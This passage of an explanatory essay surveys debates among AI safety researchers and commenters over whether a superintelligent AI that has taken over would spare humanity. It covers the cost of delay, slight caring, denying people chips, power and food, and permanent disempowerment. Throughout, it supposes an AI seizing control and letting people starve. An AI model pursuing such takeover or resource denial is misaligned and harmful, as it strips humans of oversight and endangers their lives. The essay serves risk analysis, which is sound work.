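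Greenblatt also describes AIs for which these calculations give a different result. If an AI discounted the future by 1 percent a year, a month's delay would lose it about 0.08 percent of everything it valued, some 50 million times as much as the loss of galaxies. Competition between AIs would also increase the loss from delay, as Christiano fears. And an AI might never get around to saving people. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at carrying out extremely small priorities unrelated to their other work.

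### Would an AI that cares slightly pay even that?

One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thinks Greenblatt confuses caring slightly about something with being willing to spend a slight share of one's resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, yet always find something it would rather do with the resources needed to spare them. By Ord's figures, a month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, or some 25 billion stars, which is a lot to give up for something the AI only slightly prefers.

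Greenblatt answered that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources even after learning how rich it was. He thinks people often behave this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people, who try to do the most good overall, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare anyone. The commenter still thought that Greenblatt's kind of caring fits humans much better than it fits an AI trained by trial and error to maximise rewards.

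Yudkowsky also doubts that an AI would be so generous, as the title of his essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* suggests. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong post about humans surviving under AI rule, repeats his comparison between Earth's sunlight and a couple of dollars of a billionaire's fortune, which are trivial to the billionaire but still aren't given to you. The post's author replied that billionaires can't afford to help everyone with a similar claim, whereas there is only one humanity and a superintelligence could easily preserve it. The disagreement then seems to be about whether humanity would stand out to an AI in that way.

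Even an AI that set aside resources for people might use them on the wrong thing. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* imagines an AI with a small preference for "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish that fit within some resource limit, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples of the many ways to care about people badly, not as predictions.

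Greenblatt thinks an AI could plausibly respect what existing people actually want, which would rule out most of those outcomes. He asks what humans would do if they met aliens who wanted to stay on their own planet and not have it turned into computers. He doesn't think humans would do anything the aliens considered as bad as death. Some commenters were much less sure, and others thought it risky to generalize from humans at all.

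Today's language models often sound as though they care about people, but Soares doesn't consider this much evidence that they do, because he says a model can predict how a caring person would sound without caring itself. But Christiano knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that makes it safe to assume an AI won't care about people at all. He can imagine putting the chance that it cares at least a little at 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

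The death toll depends far more on who is right about this than on the exact length of the delay. Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have even a slight reason to spare people at 85 percent. One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accepted the general argument but put that chance at no more than 10 or 15 percent. With Greenblatt's other assumption unchanged, a slight reason would then save people from expansion only about one time in ten instead of seven in ten, and perfect chip control wouldn't improve those odds.

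### What life under denial would mean

Denial could itself kill people, depending on what the AI took away. Most people would lose only AI services if it took away accelerators, but they could also go hungry if it took away the power grid. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how different regions might fare in a global catastrophe, points out that a long blackout could interrupt food storage and transport, and that a lack of fertilizer could reduce later harvests.

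Backup generators would not help for long. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) estimates that American standby generators could produce 56 percent of the country's electricity if they all ran at full capacity. But even a new generator would last only about one to three years in continuous use, and fuel might run out sooner. Restarting the grid after serious damage would be slow. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* notes that large transformers are often custom-built and take 12 to 24 months to make.

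*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists several things that can stop severe disruption from becoming a global catastrophe, including redundant infrastructure, technical experts and alternative suppliers. A hidden AI project would need many of the same things. The more spare generators, chip suppliers and engineers the AI removed to prevent such a project, the less able people would be to cope with an accident or a bad harvest.

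The AI could make up for this by supplying food and power itself. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence that cared at all about humanity could give people very good lives with few resources. It would have no use for their labor, and so no reason to mistreat them as farmers mistreat animals. But an indifferent AI would have no reason to provide food or power, so it might completely deny people chips and still let them starve.

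Even if the survivors lived comfortably, humanity would have lost nearly all of its potential. The post argues that their descendants could never match the AIs in charge, because they would have far too little matter and energy. Controlling the chip supply would probably hold them back further, since they couldn't build powerful computers even with the resources they had.

*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) suggests that most individuals might not notice much difference if humanity lost control, because almost nobody has real say in how the world works now. That is a fair point about daily life, but present rulers depend on people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, and can lose power if enough of them refuse. A ruling AI that kept all chips from people and had its own robots would need nothing from them and have nothing to fear from them. If it later found a better use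 for the resources that kept them alive, they could not stop it.
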